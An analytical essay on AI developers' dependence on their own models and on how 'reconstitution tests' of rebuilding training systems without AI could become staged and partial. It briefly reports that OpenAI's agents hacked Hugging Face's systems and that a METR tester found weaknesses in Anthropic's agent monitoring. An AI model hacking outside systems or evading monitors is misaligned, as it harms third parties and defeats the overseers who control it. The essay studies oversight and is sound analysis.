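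Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a much larger increase for the third quarter, to more than 45 times the 2024 volume per engineer. If the two figures are comparable, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Part of that increase may come from a difference in method, because the earlier figure describes a typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few very heavy users of Claude could raise substantially.

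How much all this code matters depends on what the company has lost. If the code survives, staff have to install it, start everything in the right order and find out why something doesn't work, which may require little new code. If they no longer trust the code, they have to read or replace it, and then having 45 times as much of it is a serious problem.

The 26% figure covers a broader range of tasks and measures who did the work. Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At the level below, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. In August, more than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, so at least 64% was at the lower one. Claude did none of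 the measured work fully autonomously.

Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other work records, which can show what a supervisor did but not what she could have done alone. The payroll company's director can order a failover and recognize a successful one without being able to carry one out.

Claude led only 1% of work in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If Anthropic had held a reconstitution test that month, it would have tested a company in which people still led almost everything, and the result would have been badly out of date by August.

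Some of Claude's work could also create a circular dependency. Engineers use the program Claude Code to have Claude write and run code, and Fortune reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. If a bad update broke it, engineers would have to repair it by hand or restore an older version. Neither should be difficult if they have kept a working copy, and a short drill could check whether they have.

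### What staff know about the systems

Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae. At least 82% of the staff joined after 2024, the last year in which people wrote nearly all the company's code. Many of them aren't engineers, and many of the engineers must have written code by hand elsewhere. But at most 940 current employees worked on the company's systems before Claude wrote much of the code.

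Anthropic has also been hiring fewer beginners. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an internal study that Anthropic published on 16 October. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Anthropic was growing and reorganizing at the same time, so the study can't show that AI caused the change.

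Having fewer beginners might help with a rebuild in the next year or two, because experienced engineers are more likely to have learned their trade without AI. It would become a problem later, when those engineers leave and fewer people have learned to do the same work.

The study also found that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams. Engineers who don't read it all may see some of the code for the first time during an outage. However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Claude's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval. People still make many of the decisions, and they may remember the reasons for a design even if they haven't read every line.

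### Repairs with Claude, and a pause in training

The most direct recovery evidence in *When AI builds itself* is a repair by Claude. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The repair took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

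This is good evidence that Claude can shorten a real outage, although the two to three days are an estimate because nobody repaired the same fault without Claude for comparison. Recovery can also come to depend on Claude. If the company promised a four-hour recovery based on such repairs, it could keep that promise only while Claude was available. At Facebook, the fault that engineers needed to investigate also disabled their investigation tools. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether a fault in its training systems could also disable Claude.

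Claude now also reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic checked past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Skilled human engineers had missed those bugs, so the result doesn't show how well Claude catches its own mistakes. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same mistake both times, much as NATS's backup system stopped on the flight plan that had stopped the primary.

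Anthropic has warned investors that models which help build later models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the company found such a flaw, it might want to return to an earlier version without it. People would then have to decide which version was clean, possibly without trusting any of the models that normally help them check.

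Pauses in AI development provide little evidence of how staff manage without AI. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. During such a pause, engineers can go on using finished models. Even if a company switched off every model for two weeks, its staff would mostly be keeping existing systems running, which is easier than rebuilding one that has been lost.

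### Guesses about work without AI

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams to estimate how their output with Mythos Preview, a version of Claude, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Users of a more recent internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews in an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A repair that takes ten days with Claude would take 40 days without it by the March estimate and 120 days by the later one.

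Neither number is safe to use in a recovery plan. The respondents estimated their output in ordinary work, and multiplying the time by twelve doesn't account for people who can't find a fault at all. Staff might also need much less than 120 days if they could restore an older, simpler version of the system.

METR also found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The staff were already using Claude before October 2025, so this doesn't compare working with and without AI either.

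METR has tried to make that comparison directly, though with open-source developers rather than employees of AI companies. In an experiment on data from early 2025, it found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, it began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. The results cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

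This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. METR (2026) thinks they probably understate the benefit because many of the tasks that AI would have sped up most were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR said to do without AI. Some people refused to take part.

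An invented example shows how leaving out a few tasks can change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 4 hours each by hand and 3.5 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 72 hours to 32, a saving of 56%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, AI reduces the remaining work from 32 hours to 28, and the saving appears to be about 13%.

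A reconstitution test would have the same weakness if staff could choose what to rebuild. They would have good reason to leave out the systems where they rely most on AI, which would make them look more independent of AI than they are. METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks, which would remove this choice, and shorter, more intensive ones, possibly with higher pay. At an AI developer, someone other than the participants could choose the system to rebuild.

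The experiment does not show that the developers were unable to work without AI. METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to spend 20 hours on a task that AI could finish in two. Employees would presumably try harder in a real emergency. But unwillingness matters even if people still have the skill, because those who avoid working without AI get little practice at it, and managers who ask for volunteers may get mainly the people who mind it least.

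### What outsiders can check

Financial regulators require banks and exchanges to run recovery tests. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what a developer agrees to show them.

METR's researchers had access to sensitive internal data at Anthropic, could interview staff, and were free to publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR was still able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

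Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, and the same objections could apply to a full report on a reconstitution test, which would list what staff couldn't restore.

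Ghaffary reports that Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. They could then ask for the records of any recovery drill and find out whether staff had used Claude during it.

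## How reconstitution tests at AI developers may become staged and partial

Evaluators who ask for those records may find none, because no AI developer seems to have published a reconstitution test. Any claim about how such tests will turn out is therefore a prediction by analogy. It assumes that AI developers will respond to cost and weak oversight much as other organizations have. The argument has four steps:

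1. Organizations tend to drift towards cheaper tests when realistic ones are costly and nobody outside checks them.
2. A reconstitution test would take up experts' time and delay other work.
3. Few outsiders could judge whether the test was realistic.
4. Reconstitution tests will therefore probably become easier than their published results suggest.

Someone who gave each of the first three claims an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should be only 51% confident that all three are true. The argument as a whole is therefore less certain than any one of its steps. But 51% isn't the chance of drift, because drift could still happen if one of the claims were false.

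### Why tests become cheaper

At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, a live test of the guards cost between $50,000 and $85,000, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Sites therefore simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them with real guards. Guards described leaks and substitutions, and some participants had reportedly disabled the sensors that registered simulated gunshots by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

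The 2012 leak at the same plant happened during an inspection that followed a real security breach, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It ended up with shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The heading labeled it a test key, but the employees said they hadn't noticed.

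These cases support only part of the claim. Government inspectors were checking the guards, so the cases show that people take shortcuts even under supervision, not that a lack of supervision causes them. The cases also don't show tests getting easier over time, since the guards described much the same practices over nearly twenty years. And in 2003 the simulations were more useful than the live test, despite being cheaper, because they predicted defeats that the compromised live test failed to show.

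Google and Facebook are the best counterexamples to the idea that drills become staged and partial. Their drills became harder over the years, apparently without a regulator demanding it. But both companies had real failures often enough to learn whether their drills worked. An AI developer might go many years without losing all its AI systems, and until then nothing would show that its tests were too easy. If developers had to switch off their models more often, for example for security reasons, their tests would probably improve.

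### What a rebuild would cost

Nobody seems to have published how much staff time a reconstitution test takes. By rough estimates from Anthropic's staff, a rebuild that takes ten working days with AI would take 40 to 120 without it. For a team of twelve, that is 480 to 1,440 engineer-days, though the true figure could be well outside this range.

Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. At that pace, even a 40-day test would keep twelve experts away while their colleagues finished at least one model. A full-sized rebuild would also occupy chips that the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers.

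AI developers can probably afford a full reconstitution test. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models, so a delay should matter less there. But the company would have to release particular people for the test, and a manager who lends her best engineers still has her own deadlines.

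### Who could judge the result

An outsider can't judge a claim to have rebuilt "the training system" without knowing what the system contains, which developers usually keep secret. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the independent evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits.

Outside reviewers have often had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Outsiders with a few days to check a rebuild might also have to rely on AI agents.

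In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced longer assessments by four organizations. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, and Transluce has a six-week engagement. All four assessments concern how models behave or how OpenAI tests and monitors them, and none covers whether staff could rebuild a system without AI.

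The rules on talking to employees would matter a great deal in a reconstitution test, because the engineers who took part would know what the organizers had left out. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

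Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the weeks before the announcement, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reports.

Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it, but says that those it has worked with before decide what to publish.

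Outsiders have nevertheless disagreed with developers in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a February 2026 Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

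Small teams can find practical faults too. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

Checking a rebuild is also easier than doing one. An evaluator could compare the full list of components with those the engineers rebuilt, then search the usage logs for AI sessions during the test. OpenAI already says it will give assessors source code, training data and technical documentation where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So the claim that few outsiders could judge a test may stop being true fairly soon if developers give evaluators access.

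### The shortcuts to expect

Most of the likely shortcuts would seem reasonable to the people planning the test. The table lists each shortcut and the claim that passing the test would still support. Low-level code tells the chips how to do calculations, and a data pipeline collects and cleans the material a model learns from.

| Form of the test | What a pass would still support |
|---|---|
| Engineers spend an afternoon discussing how they would rebuild the system | They agree on the main steps and who would take them |
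| They rebuild the system for a small, old model | People can still train a model of that kind |
| They use an older AI assistant | Staff could cope with losing only the newer models |
| They follow documentation that an AI wrote | Staff can use the documentation if it survives and is correct |
| Organizers choose the experts and tell them in advance | The company's best-prepared people can do the work |
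| AI-written low-level code, data pipelines or suppliers' services stay in place | Staff can rebuild the rest while those parts keep working |
| The test ends when training starts | The rebuilt parts can run together |
| The company publishes "passed" without the scope | Someone at the company judged that something worked |

Whether AI help is a shortcut depends on the loss the company is preparing for. If an outage has taken away only the newest model, engineers could reasonably use last year's model and anything an AI has already written. If the company fears that a flaw has passed from one model to the next, it may not be able to trust last year's model, the documentation or the low-level code. The company may test only for the outage and later wrongly cite the pass as evidence that it could deal with the flaw.

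Staff may also narrow the test themselves, as some developers did in METR's experiment.

A developer that ends its reconstitution test when training starts would be assuming, without testing, that the rest of the work would succeed. Similarly, the unit that guarded the US energy secretary scored well on tests in 2011 and 2012 partly because it automatically passed sections it had not completed, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests*.

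### Twelve engineers, ten days

Suppose an AI developer announces that twelve engineers rebuilt its training system in ten working days without using its current AI model. The announcement alone wouldn't show that any twelve of its engineers could start from nothing, work without help and have the company training its best models again within two weeks, but many readers would conclude that.

The company first concedes that it chose the twelve and gave them six weeks' notice. Each spent half of the notice period, 15 working days, studying the system, and could ask the current model for explanations. Together they spent 180 working days preparing and 120 rebuilding, or 25 days each. The test therefore shows that twelve selected experts can study and rebuild the system in five weeks of work each, with AI available to teach them for the first three.

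The rebuilt system also trains only a small model on 64 chips, whereas the current model needs 20,000. If each chip fails once in five years on average, one of the 64 will fail about every four weeks, but one of the 20,000 will fail about every two hours. The rebuilt system may therefore never have had to handle a failed chip. The test supports only the claim that the developer can rebuild a small training system.

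The engineers also had last year's AI assistant, and nobody recorded how much of the code it wrote. The test therefore shows that the engineers and an older AI could do the job together, but not whether the engineers could do it alone.

The engineers worked from a 300-page manual that the current model had written before the test. Allowing the manual was sensible because it might well survive a real outage. But the engineers may have followed steps they didn't understand, and they would have been stuck if one had been wrong. The test result depends on the manual as well as the assistant.

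The company then admits that the low-level code and the data pipeline stayed in place. The engineers rebuilt 36 of the 90 components it lists, or 40%, and connected them to the 54 that were still working. The count alone doesn't show whether they rebuilt the easiest components or the hardest.

On the tenth day, training started, the model's errors began to fall, and the team ended the test. Nobody measured the system's speed or compared a finished model with the original, so the test showed that the system starts, but not that the company could use it. If the rebuilt system ran at 30% of the original's speed, a training run that normally takes 60 days would take 200.

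Finally, a former employee mentions that another group tried in the spring and gave up after three weeks. The company had not published that attempt.

Twelve well-prepared experts, using an older AI and an AI-written manual, replaced 40% of the components of a small training system and got it to start running, after an earlier group had failed. The company still learned something, and it probably knows its weaknesses better than a rival that has tried nothing. But a company that couldn't rebuild its real system might easily have passed the same test, so the pass should barely raise anyone's confidence that this company could rebuild its own.

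### Where the analogy may fail

A reconstitution test avoids much of the danger that deters organizations from realistic drills. Engineers can rebuild a training system on separate machines while the live one keeps running, and customers notice nothing if the rebuild fails. By contrast, an exchange that trades from its recovery site, as India's regulator requires, puts real orders at risk. A developer therefore has less reason than an exchange to leave out the difficult parts, provided it can spare people and chips for the test.

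Developers can also measure a partial success. After 30 days, for example, a company might report that its rebuilt system ran at 40% of the original's speed and produced a model with 85% of the original's score on the same tests. Readers would learn more from these figures than from a pass, and staff would have less reason to stop early or hide an unfinished rebuild. The company could repeat the test a year later to see whether the figures had improved.

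The promised outside evaluators could make the largest difference. Amodei has said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. If an evaluator with that freedom also chose the components, a developer would struggle to make the test easier without being noticed. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, each Apollo report will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess, and the same rule would be useful for reconstitution tests.

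In other respects, AI developers are worse placed than a bank or a payroll company, because their systems change so quickly that test results soon go out of date. If Anthropic kept finishing models as fast as it did between July and October, it would finish eight or more between yearly tests. An old test might still be useful, since several models may share one training system, but someone would have to check what had changed.

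Staff may also lose skill between tests. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organizations that replace people with AI lose the ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults, and often discover this only when something breaks. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes a hypothetical engineer who wrote a payment service's code for retrying failed payments. Over six months she approves a series of AI-generated changes to it that all pass their tests. When customers are charged twice, she confidently looks for the fault where it would have been in her original version.

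Neither paper measures how much skill people lose, and a reconstitution test would give staff some practice. But if staff still lose skill, the same test will become harder for them every year. An organizer who wants to keep reporting a pass would have to make the test easier, even if nobody meant to cut costs.

### Signs to look for

Developers could publish most of the details needed to check this prediction without revealing how their systems work.

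| Detail | Suggests drift | Suggests the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Notice given | Chosen experts get longer to prepare | Whoever is on duty starts within hours |
| Share of components included | It falls, or the company stops reporting it | It rises and includes low-level code and data pipelines |
| AI help allowed | The company permits more help each time | The company bars whatever help the loss would remove |
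| Stopping point | The test ends when training starts | The test ends when the new model matches the original |
| Failures | Every published test is a pass | The company reports failed attempts and repeats the failed steps |
| Choice of scope | The team under test decides | An outsider chooses from the full list of components |

Readers would need at least two tests, described in the same terms, to detect drift, because the first may be small for a good reason, as Google's first disaster tests were. If the second test covered more components and allowed less AI help, that would count against the prediction, even if the engineers did worse. A better result from a narrower test would count in its favour.

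Developers could make the comparison easier by giving an evaluator the list of components, the permitted AI help and the stopping point before each test. If the engineers then had to leave something out, the change would be on record.

Developers may also run no reconstitution tests at all, just as many organizations never rehearse a full restoration. A developer that says nothing publicly about testing may still run demanding tests and keep the results secret to protect its systems.
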